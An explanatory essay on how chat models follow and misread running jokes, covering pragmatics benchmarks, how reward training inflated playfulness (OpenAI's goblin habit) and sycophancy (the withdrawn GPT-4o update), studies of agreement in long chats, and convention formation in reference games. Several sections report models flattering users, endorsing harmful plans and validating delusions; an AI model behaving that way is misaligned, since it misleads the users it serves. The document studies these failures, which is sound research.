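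Models can also misinterpret a friendly remark as hostile. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests how models and people interpret questions whose meaning depends on the situation. In one, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but one model chose the meaning "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 difficult questions, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, while people scored 88%. These results exaggerate the usual gap, because Arai and Ren selected the questions partly for disagreement between models and people.

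Other errors go in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues describe a sneering comment about a person with Down syndrome becoming a lawyer, which a model interpreted as praise for the achievement. The model correctly treated the comment as indirect but replaced its meaning with a more acceptable one, so models don't simply lean towards the serious reading.

In both studies, the models judged remarks between other people and chose from a list of answers. A chat model has to recognise a joke addressed to it, without answer options that hint at a hidden meaning. In the *LikeBench* example about Amazon's free coffee, one of the weaker sample replies takes the joke literally: "Perhaps Amazon has calculated this balance carefully in their benefits package."

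### When the user stops joking

A misread joke can lead an assistant to react too little or too much, as *Sarc7* (2025), a test of sarcasm, points out. In the chat about the Minister, a model could go wrong in either of these ways:

| User's message | A reply that gets the frame wrong | A reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Message 12: "My train's cancelled. Guess who." | "I can't tell who cancelled it, but the operator's website may give a reason." | "So he's got his hands on the railways now. When do you need to be there?" |
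| Message 15: the delay made the user miss a visit to their father in hospital | "The Minister has outdone himself! Shall we demand his resignation?" | "I'm sorry you didn't get to see him. Could you still ring the ward this evening?" |

A model that relied too much on the latest messages would typically make the mistake of replying literally to message 12, since the eight messages before it were serious. A model with a lasting playful mood would typically make the mistake of joking after message 15. If the evidence against such a mood is right, the second mistake should be easier to avoid, because the news that changes the tone is in the latest message, while the joke needed for message 12 is much further back.

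Message 15 doesn't mention sadness or worry, but models can detect emotional weight without such words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested six small open models on 96 short scenes, such as a kitchen table set for two with a photo and a small urn across from one of the seats. A classifier using the models' activity could distinguish these scenes from neutral ones perfectly. It was slightly less accurate at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed than it was for texts that named the emotion. A leading chat model would therefore almost certainly register that a missed hospital visit is serious, though its reply may not reflect this.

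Users can also drop a joke by not answering it. If the model makes a remark about the Minister in reply to message 13 and the user ignores it, a friend in the model's place would probably take the hint. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) suggests that models may find this difficult. Most of the models it tested interpreted what someone implied in words almost as well as people did. When the only response was silence, they scored 0.45, compared with 0.91 for people. A user who ignores a joke and keeps typing is not quite silent, but the model still has to notice that a response to the joke is missing.

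There is little data on unannounced changes of this kind. *ConvoDrift* (2026) labels changes of tone from turn to turn in chats with an assistant, but in its sample conversation the user explicitly asks for a change, requesting a more formal version of a post about recovery. The user then asks only for a shorter version, and the assistant goes back to the chatty style and hashtags of its first attempt. So an assistant can also drop a tone when the user has no reason to expect it.

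The hardest messages are both joking and serious. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to users in distress, instructed simulated users with mild distress to mix in humour, make light of their problems or use jokes to deflect. In the chat about the Minister, message 15 might read, "The Minister has excelled himself. Missed Dad's visiting hours." The user is still joking but is also really disappointed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be able to detect this, since Sofroniew and colleagues also found that it has a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. Ignoring the joke might seem stiff and building on it might seem callous, so it is safer to respond to the missed visit first and let the user decide whether to bring the Minister back.

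## How training rewards playfulness and agreement

Two models could recognise the Minister joke equally well and still answer it differently, one with a quip about the railways and the other with a list of later trains. Part of the difference comes from post-training, in which developers reward some replies over others. This can make a model more willing to joke along with a user, but also more willing to agree with whatever the user says. Joking along and agreeing are easy to confuse in a friendly chat.

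### From liking to reward

In the standard method, people read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Two replies with equal scores should each be chosen 50% of the time. If people choose a reply that jokes about the Minister over a plain one 60% of the time, the joking reply's score has to be about 0.4 higher.

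Next, the chat model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chat model from moving too far from where it started. If training found the perfect balance between reward and penalty, the result would be

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*y*) / β),

where *y* is a reply and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, a mild preference has a large effect. Suppose the model used to joke in 10% of its replies to messages like the one about the printer. With β = 0.1, the 60–40 preference multiplies the odds of a joke by about 58, and the model now jokes in about 86% of its replies. The raters only liked the joking reply slightly more often, but the model now jokes nearly every time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, but it pushes in the same direction.

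Companies combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. The weight of each reward affects how the model behaves.

Training can encourage running jokes without anyone rewarding them specifically. Raters who choose the joking answer to message 1 reward a general habit of playing along with nicknames. Rewarding the callback in message 12 specifically would require training data with long chats in which a joke lapses and returns. A user's thumbs-up on that reply might help, but it doesn't show whether the user liked the joke or the advice about trains.

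### What developers ask for

Developers also write down how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks for "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit" and an assistant that doesn't take itself too seriously. By default, however, the model should sound more like a colleague than a close friend.

Users can change this default by writing in a different tone. The guidelines treat "Yo! What's up?" as a mistake in reply to "Hello" but as correct in reply to "yooooooooo", where a formal greeting is the mistake. Some of the mirroring that users notice is therefore intended.

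The guidelines also limit joking. When a user says they feel a bit sad, OpenAI rejects a reply joking that cosmic rays have been flipping the model's bits and getting it down, because the model is pretending to have feelings. When another user dreads Monday, OpenAI rejects a suggestion to declare it a day for comfortable socks, because the joke isn't subtle.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026. The main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and the model's capabilities, not humour. The notes also show that a model's manner can change without retraining. In January 2026, OpenAI edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before a chat) to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Less than three weeks later, another update made its tone "more measured and grounded". If a model suddenly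 stops joking about the Minister, an update may be the cause, rather than a lost message.

On sycophancy, Anthropic's Amanda Askell says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that Claude can care for people by telling them things that are hard to hear, without being harsh. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, *Claude's constitution*, acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. OpenAI has the same difficulty, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec.

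Post-training doesn't make every model more playful. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it lowered the activity of the vectors for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic", and raised it for "reflective" and "brooding". The changes were similar for neutral and emotional questions (correlation 0.90). The researchers suggest that training may have pushed the model away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

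### The goblins

A model can also repeat a joke that no user made. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had come across a few examples and asked for the words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation".

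Many of the goblins came from one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies were only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in the rest:

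(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The instructions could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with those words. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can create a habit.

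Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions of the creatures rose with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Some of the playful replies that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model wrote about goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's replies as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

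OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo found this instruction twice in the same prompt.

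This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include the most direct test, training the same model with and without the reward. Still, the concentration in one setting, the higher scores and the parallel rise elsewhere are strong evidence that training was the source.

The goblins are a running joke only in a loose sense, because nobody in the conversation made the first joke and later mentions don't build on it. They also affect how to interpret real callbacks. A word is good evidence that the model has used an earlier joke only if the following ratio is high:

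P(word appears | the joke is in the chat) / P(word appears | the joke is not in the chat).

"The Minister for Delays" would almost never appear unless the user had introduced him, so the ratio is very large. If the user had called the printer a goblin instead, a remark from GPT-5.5 about a goblin on the railway line would be much weaker evidence that the model had picked up the user's joke, because it might have mentioned a goblin anyway.

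### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Rewards can increase agreement in the same way they increase playfulness. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* later described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

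The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above an agreeable one, while the click reward scores the agreeable reply 2 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the click reward 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable reply wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, even though the scores from each reward are the same.

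OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no test measured sycophancy specifically. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with.

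OpenAI confirmed that the problem was not caused by a line in the system prompt that many people had blamed. Willison (2025) published a comparison of leaked versions of the prompt from before and after the first fix. The older version contained instructions for GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone over the conversation, including "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The newer version contained instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid flattery. Other observers reported that the "vibe" line had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared. Changing the prompt was a temporary workaround.

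While that line was in place, ChatGPT had an explicit instruction to copy how its users talked. If it picked up someone's jokes during that period, the instruction was part of the reason.

### Matching, praising and endorsing

A reply to a joke can match its tone, praise it or endorse its content. The user in the invented chat might write, "The Minister will only cancel Friday's train as well, so I'm skipping the interview."

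| What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|
| Matches the tone | "He does have form. Could you catch an earlier one, before he's had his breakfast?" |
| Praises the joke | "That's brilliant. You should write comedy." |
| Endorses the message | "Quite right. Why bother, with the Minister against you?" |

The first reply continues the joke and is still meant to get the user to the interview. The second may be insincere but does little harm by itself. The third could make the user miss out on a job.

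In a similar case from OpenAI's guidelines, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. The recommended reply sympathises and says that such stories often become funny later. One rejected reply matches the teenager's casual tone but suggests sneaking out of the window. In another example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. OpenAI rejects a reply that only praises the poem, because it doesn't mention that the haiku departs from the traditional syllable pattern.

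A chatbot can also praise a user's humour and endorse the idea behind it in the same response. In a post from the week of the GPT-4o withdrawal, Willison (2025) quotes a chatbot's response to a business idea for a gag gift. The chatbot called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and said it could take off. The idea was meant to be funny, but the chatbot treated a good joke as a good business. This single anecdote doesn't show how often models overrate their users' humour.

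To measure that, researchers could show a model the same joke in separate chats, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's, and ask for a rating out of ten:

overrating = average rating as the user's joke − average rating as a stranger's joke.

Comparing the model's joke ratings with people's would not be enough, because a model that rates every joke generously would look as if it were flattering the user.

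Anthropic has applied a related standard to advice, using an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave "praise proportional to the merit of ideas". In figures that Willison quotes, 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance included sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, so a model that is usually frank can still be much more agreeable on particular subjects.

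### Does a shared history make models more agreeable?

People often find it harder to contradict a friend than a stranger, and a long, joking chat might also make a model less likely to contradict its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of real chat histories, though not of jokes. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens.

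The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the dilemmas from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

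Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation, and with a memory profile that summarised what that conversation revealed about the student. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | With the student's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
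| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The large increases occurred with memory profiles accompanied by a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues think such prompts may matter more than the user's history. They also built the profiles themselves, so the results may not apply to the memory features in commercial products.

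Something other than familiarity also seems to be at work. When the researchers used unrelated, machine-written conversations as context, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. How accurately a model had inferred the student's personality made no significant difference. (The Llama results are less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones after they made the model produce nonsense.)

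A second experiment tested whether models reflected a user's political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible government policies on ten subjects, and the students rated how close each explanation was to their own views. The chat history alone made no significant difference. Students rated the explanations as closer to their views only when the model could infer those views from the chat, and the difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

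A callback is probably more like this second result, since it also depends on information from the chat. Jain and colleagues didn't measure this directly and leave the mirroring of tone and style to future research.

### When a friendly tone affects the advice

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured warmth and agreement separately. Warmth, or affective alignment, covers tone, rapport and emotional validation. Agreement, or epistemic alignment, covers whether a model adopts the user's beliefs or gives up its own position. They asked nine models questions with and without a description of an invented user, with details such as age, job and personality, and had another model compare the replies.

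Personal details generally made the replies more validating and more deferential, but their effect on independence depended on the situation. When users asked for advice, personal details made the models challenge the assumptions in their questions more often. In debates, they made the models more open to the user's position, and in moral judgements they had no clear effect on independence. In a longer test, one copy of a Qwen model defended a position for ten rounds while another argued against it. The defender gave up its position significantly more often when the challenger's arguments drew on invented personal experience.

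Kelley and Riedl suggest that models learn different behaviour for different roles. An adviser uses personal details to work out what is wrong, while a friend uses them to find common ground. If so, a running joke might make the model act more like a friend for the rest of a chat. The user who has joked about the Minister might then get gentler comments on the cover letter than a stranger would. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the users in these experiments were invented, so the effect in real chats could be smaller or absent.

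Warmth and agreement also appear to be linked inside a model. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give in when users pushed back on its answers. Steering it with the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user believes their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggests coincidence and proposes a test in which the user paints something specific and dated and has a witness seal it away. With more of the "loving" vector, Claude calls the paintings a gift and encourages the user to paint happier subjects, and with less of it, Claude rejects the claim more bluntly. With less of the "calm" vector, Claude swears and tells the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

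These results concern happiness, love and calm, so it is only a guess that a playful tone would also increase agreement. The unsteered reply shows that a model can be polite and still disagree. But developers who reduce sycophancy by making a model colder may also make it less tactful.

### The comparison with improvising actors

Agreement can have serious consequences in long chats. Jain and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a ChatGPT user who, over 300 hours of conversation, came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

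Such a chat is like improvised theatre, where actors learn to accept whatever their partner has established and add to it, a rule known as "yes, and". If one actor says the floor is lava, the other climbs onto a chair, because pointing out that it's only carpet would ruin the scene. A chat model also continues from whatever is already in the text, including its own replies. After many messages about a great discovery, another message about the discovery fits better than sudden doubt. The Minister grows in the same way, from a printer to a politician with a form, and then to a man in charge of the railways.

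But actors know that they are in a play. In Bateson's terms, they share a play frame, and either can leave it if the other gets hurt. The ChatGPT user took the story literally, so there was no shared frame, and the rule that makes a scene work became dangerous.

Claude's unsteered reply to the painter shows that a model can continue the text without accepting every premise, although the comparison makes agreement sound unavoidable. The large differences between models in Jain and colleagues' experiment suggest that training matters a great deal. The comparison also does not explain why unrelated conversations made some of those models more agreeable, since there was no scene to continue in the later dilemmas.

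### Telling courtesy from sycophancy

Joining in a joke can be good conversation. People often support each other's humour, and a model that answered every joke literally would be tiresome to talk to. OpenAI's guidelines include an example in which a user excitedly announces that they are going to be a lawyer, and the model wrongly replies that law school is a lot of work. Jain and colleagues also warn that removing all sycophancy could remove forms of personalisation and empathy that people value.

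It is easier to tell a courteous reply from a sycophantic one when the model has a reason to disagree. The user's enjoyment doesn't distinguish them, because people may enjoy both. Suppose the user has pasted in a job advert with a Thursday deadline. In one version of the chat, they write, "I'll send the letter on Friday." In another, they write, "The Minister never hurries, so neither will I. The letter goes out on Friday." A courteous reply to the second message might be, "The Minister can afford to wait, but the advert says Thursday." A sycophantic one would praise the user for following the Minister's example and leave out the deadline.

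Researchers could run each version many times and calculate

gap = P(model mentions Thursday | serious version) − P(model mentions Thursday | joking version).

A gap near zero would mean the model can play along without giving worse advice. A large gap would suggest sycophancy but wouldn't prove it. The model might have failed to check the date because it was focused on the joke, or it might have taken the plan to send the letter on Friday as part of the joke.

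A second advert, with a deadline on the following Monday, would help separate these explanations. Here the correction is good news, because the user has more time than they thought. A model that is merely distracted by the joke should leave out both deadlines about equally often, while a sycophantic model should usually mention the Monday deadline and leave out the Thursday one.

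## Whether a model and a user build a shared reference

The joke "the Minister for Delays" is also a name. When the user writes "Guess who" in message 12, they assume the model will recognise the reference. The model may reply aptly because it tracks what information it shares with the user, or only because message 1 is still in the text. Psychologists have long studied how two people come to share a name for something, and researchers have recently repeated some of those experiments with models.

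### The tangram game

The best-known experiment uses tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, which have no established names. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had one person, the director, get another, the matcher, to put 12 tangrams in a particular order. The two could not see each other's arrangements but could talk as much as they needed (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992). They played six times with the same figures in different orders.

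When two people repeatedly refer to the same thing, their descriptions start long and get shorter. In an example from Ji, Bergey and colleagues' *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), "a dog smiling and looking left with its tail pointed up" becomes "happy dog". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the two people create such a label together. The director, who has to identify the thing for the other person, offers a description, and the two repair, expand or replace it until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low.

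When two people accept a label, it becomes part of their common ground, the information that both have and that each takes the other to have. In an example from *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), Alan calls his feet "my dogs", and he and Barbara must reach the mutual belief that he means his feet. If Barbara understands him but Alan thinks she is looking for his pets, they have not yet reached that belief. Clark and Brennan call the process of reaching it grounding.

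In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for an agreement on how to see a thing as well as what to call it. *When conceptual pacts are broken* contrasts pacts with precedent, in which people reuse an expression because they associate it with the object. A matcher should expect "happy dog" from anybody if it is only a precedent, but mainly from the partner who agreed to it if it is a pact. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which speakers did not necessarily use an established label with a new partner, and dropped it without discussion when the goal of the task changed.

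### What a running joke has in common with a pact

The nickname "the Minister" is specific to one user and one chat, and a stranger who read "the Minister again" would not think of a printer. The nickname also gets shorter with use, from "the Minister for Delays" to "the Minister" and finally to the "who" in "Guess who". The user can also change the joke, for example by dismissing the Minister or putting him in charge of the railways.

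When a user blames the Minister for a train, they apply an existing label to something new. Ji and colleagues tested whether people do this with tangrams. In their experiment, 151 pairs of people described some figures separately, played the game with other figures, and then described the original ones again. Partners' descriptions of the figures they had never discussed became more alike, and people reused more of their wording from the game for figures that looked more like the ones in it. The increase in similarity was small (0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1), but it suggests that a pact can be a shared way of seeing things and not only a label for one object. The user is likewise extending the idea that an obstructive official is behind life's delays.

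A pact saves effort, but people often put extra effort into a joke. A good callback may be longer than the last one because it adds a twist. A reference that gets shorter is therefore a better sign of a pact in the tangram game than in a chat about the Minister.

### Comparing partners with strangers

As with convergence, similar wording is evidence of a pact only if it is more common between partners than between strangers. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and 42 pairs of people from an existing collection of recorded games.

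In this version, one player describes a highlighted piece on a board of 20, and the other has to pick it. A correct guess earns a point and the players swap roles. A wrong guess costs two points and the round continues. Since the models could not click, each piece carried a two-letter tag that they were not allowed to mention in their descriptions. The models had the full history of words and images, and were not instructed to be brief or to reuse labels.

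Wang and colleagues then built artificial pairs. They took a round from one real pair and matched it with a round from another in which the players had identified the same shape at about the same stage of the game. Where possible, the rounds also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Both members of an artificial pair had talked about the shape before, but not with each other. This produced 21 artificial human pairs and 20 artificial agent pairs, for which one can calculate

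partner effect = overlap with the real partner − overlap with the stranger.

The comparison is stricter than the one Chen and colleagues used for function words in ChatGPT conversations, because the strangers here are also talking about the same thing.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Words to describe a piece the first time | 29.0 | 71.7 |
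| Words to describe it the second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |
| Turns with a shared expression, real partners | about 20% | 97.9% |
| Turns with a shared expression, artificial pairs | very few | 98.2% |

People almost halved the length of their descriptions the second time, while the agents cut theirs by less than 4%. People also needed fewer turns as the game went on, but the agents needed about two throughout and failed more often in later rounds. For people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were nearly seven times higher with the real partner than with a stranger, but for the agents the odds did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated without forming pacts. An agent might describe the piece people called "the batman" as a lime-green crown with three prongs on a low, notched rectangle, and another agent that had never interacted with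 the first would describe it in much the same way.

There is strong evidence that the agents failed to shorten their descriptions, but the evidence on overlap is weaker. The agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two turns shared something. Strangers already scored 98.2%, so real partners could have scored at most 1.8 points higher, even if they had formed pacts. A second measure, which counted how much shared material each round contained, did show slightly more reuse between real partners in the middle of the game.

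The "strangers" were also copies of the same model, and all the agents saw boards from a single human session, so they were likely to sound alike anyway. Their games ended as soon as one of them mentioned a tag, so an agent pair discussed each piece 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. However, *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of five models other than GPT-5, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also failed to form conventions as people do. But all these models have since had stronger successors, and none of the experiments involved jokes or a human partner.

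### When one of the partners is a person

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people play the tangram game with GPT-5 and with each other. Each pair described the same ten figures five times, taking turns as director, and learned after each guess whether it was right.

| Pair | Correct guesses, start to end | Words per description, start to end |
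|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The results from the two copies of GPT-5 complicate Wang and colleagues' account. The copies had the same habits from the start but still got almost half the figures wrong at first, so shared habits alone can't explain their later success. They must have learned something from the history of the game that made them more accurate, though they didn't use it to shorten their descriptions.

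Pairs of a person and GPT-5 did worst, perhaps partly because people mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, its descriptions became about as short as people's, but the mixed pairs still guessed less accurately and shared fewer words than pairs of people. With its original instructions, GPT-5 was also no more likely to keep a description after its human partner guessed correctly than after a wrong guess. A person would normally take a correct guess as a sign that the partner had accepted the description.

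A nickname avoids some of these difficulties. The user supplies the comparison in words, so the user and the model don't have to agree on what an odd shape looks like. A model that plays tangrams badly with people could still use the nickname "the Minister" well.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), one partner described pictures of baskets to another, the matcher. One pair of people had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, with the matcher contributing some of the words. Another pair called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", using their shared effort as common ground. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell sharply, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. It also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked.

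A model can shorten its labels if someone tells it to. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, had pairs of models play the basket game under two sets of instructions. When the instructions asked them to be informative but concise, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words per round. When they told it outright to shorten its descriptions from round to round, it used about 76% fewer, settled on labels such as "rect picnic", and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round. So the model had the ability but did not work out from the general principle that it was time to use it. (The two sets of instructions differed in other ways too, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole effect.)

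### Understanding a short label and producing one

A model that doesn't shorten its own descriptions may still understand a partner who does. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested these two abilities separately in five models of the time. Each game used four similar photographs, and each photograph came up six times.

As speakers, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while two open models repeated themselves. When told to be brief, the stronger models wrote shorter messages but kept changing their wording, so they didn't settle on a label. They produced short, stable labels only after Hua and Artzi also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages.

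As listeners, the models read descriptions from real human games, and these descriptions got shorter each time. When the photographs appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude eventually identified every one. Without the history, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% over the game, because the later descriptions were harder to understand on their own. The history clearly helped, but perhaps not by linking descriptions to pictures. Each photograph kept the same letter throughout, so a model could match a new message to an old one and repeat its letter.

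That kind of matching may be all a listener needs to follow a running joke. "The Minister again" makes sense to any reader who can find the earlier message in which the printer got its title. These results predict trouble when the model has to refer to the joke itself. A model that never shortens its references might write, "It seems the Minister for Delays, as you call your printer, has struck again." The reply refers to the joke correctly, but explains it as if the user might not know it.

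### Training models to form conventions

People have a reason to save words because speaking takes effort, but a model has no such built-in reason. During post-training, rewards based on human preferences also tend to make replies longer. Two projects in 2025 tried to give models an incentive to be brief.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, drew on 2,000 television scripts for examples of characters mentioning something again in fewer words. They trained small versions of Gemma and Llama to prefer the shorter wording for things that had already come up and the full wording for new ones. The models also learned to write a special marker before anything they were mentioning again.

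In the test, a word game, the speaker had to describe an object such as a dustpan without using the word, and the same objects returned six times. Gemma's messages shrank by 26% and Llama's by 14%, while the untrained versions often wrote more as the game went on. By the end, the trained models introduced less than one new word per message. Training barely changed their scores on a general test of ability. People still did better, with final messages of about 17 characters compared with Gemma's 31. However, Hua and colleagues left out the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions instead of settling on a label, because they had probably misunderstood the task.

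Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used no examples of human conventions at all. A speaker model wrote four descriptions of an image, and a listener model guessed from each. If *L* is the number of words, training favoured

best description = the one with the smallest *L* among those that led to a correct guess

over every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess. In games with human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while correct guesses rose by about 15%. For tangrams, the descriptions became 29% shorter and correct guesses rose by 27%. Rewarding success alone produced longer messages, and rewarding brevity alone left a simulated listener guessing at close to chance.

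The rule never rewarded reusing an earlier label, but the model learned to do so anyway, presumably because an old label is often the shortest description that still works. Something that looks like a pact can therefore develop from the pressure to be understood and to be brief. But neither project compared real partners with artificial pairs, so the training may have taught the models to shorten labels for any partner, whether or not that partner had agreed to them.

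### Which behaviour would show a pact about the Minister

Most of what a model does with the joke could follow from the text alone.

| What the model does | What could explain it without a pact |
|---|---|
| Calls the printer "the Minister" in its next reply | Copying |
| Understands "Guess who" in message 12 | Retrieving message 1 and knowing that cancelled trains cause delays |
| Writes "He's at it again", with no explanation | Imitating a user who has already shortened the name |
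| Switches to "the Under-Secretary" after the user demotes him | Following the most recent name in the text |
| Drops the nickname when someone else takes over the keyboard | Little, unless the newcomer's wording prompts it |

The artificial-pair control can distinguish a shared history from shared habits, but it can't show whether the model and the user have agreed on a reference or the model is just making good use of the transcript. If we matched the model's reply with a chat in which a different user had joked about a different printer, that chat would almost certainly not mention a Minister for Delays. The reply would therefore overlap far more with the real user's messages, but simple copying would produce the same result.

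A change of partner could. Suppose message 12 reads, "This is Priya, I'm borrowing the laptop. The printer's jammed again." The Minister is still in the text, and the printer makes him an even better match than the train did. But Priya has never heard of him. Someone who kept track of common ground would say "the printer", or tell her about the nickname before using it. Researchers could generate many replies to this message and to the same request from the original user, and calculate

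partner effect = P(unexplained nickname | original user) − P(unexplained nickname | Priya).

A model that works only from what is in the text should score near zero. A high score would show that the model takes account of who knows the joke, which is a large part of what a pact requires. A third version could have Priya add that she has heard all about the Minister, to test whether any interruption makes the model more formal. If not, the model should go back to using the nickname.

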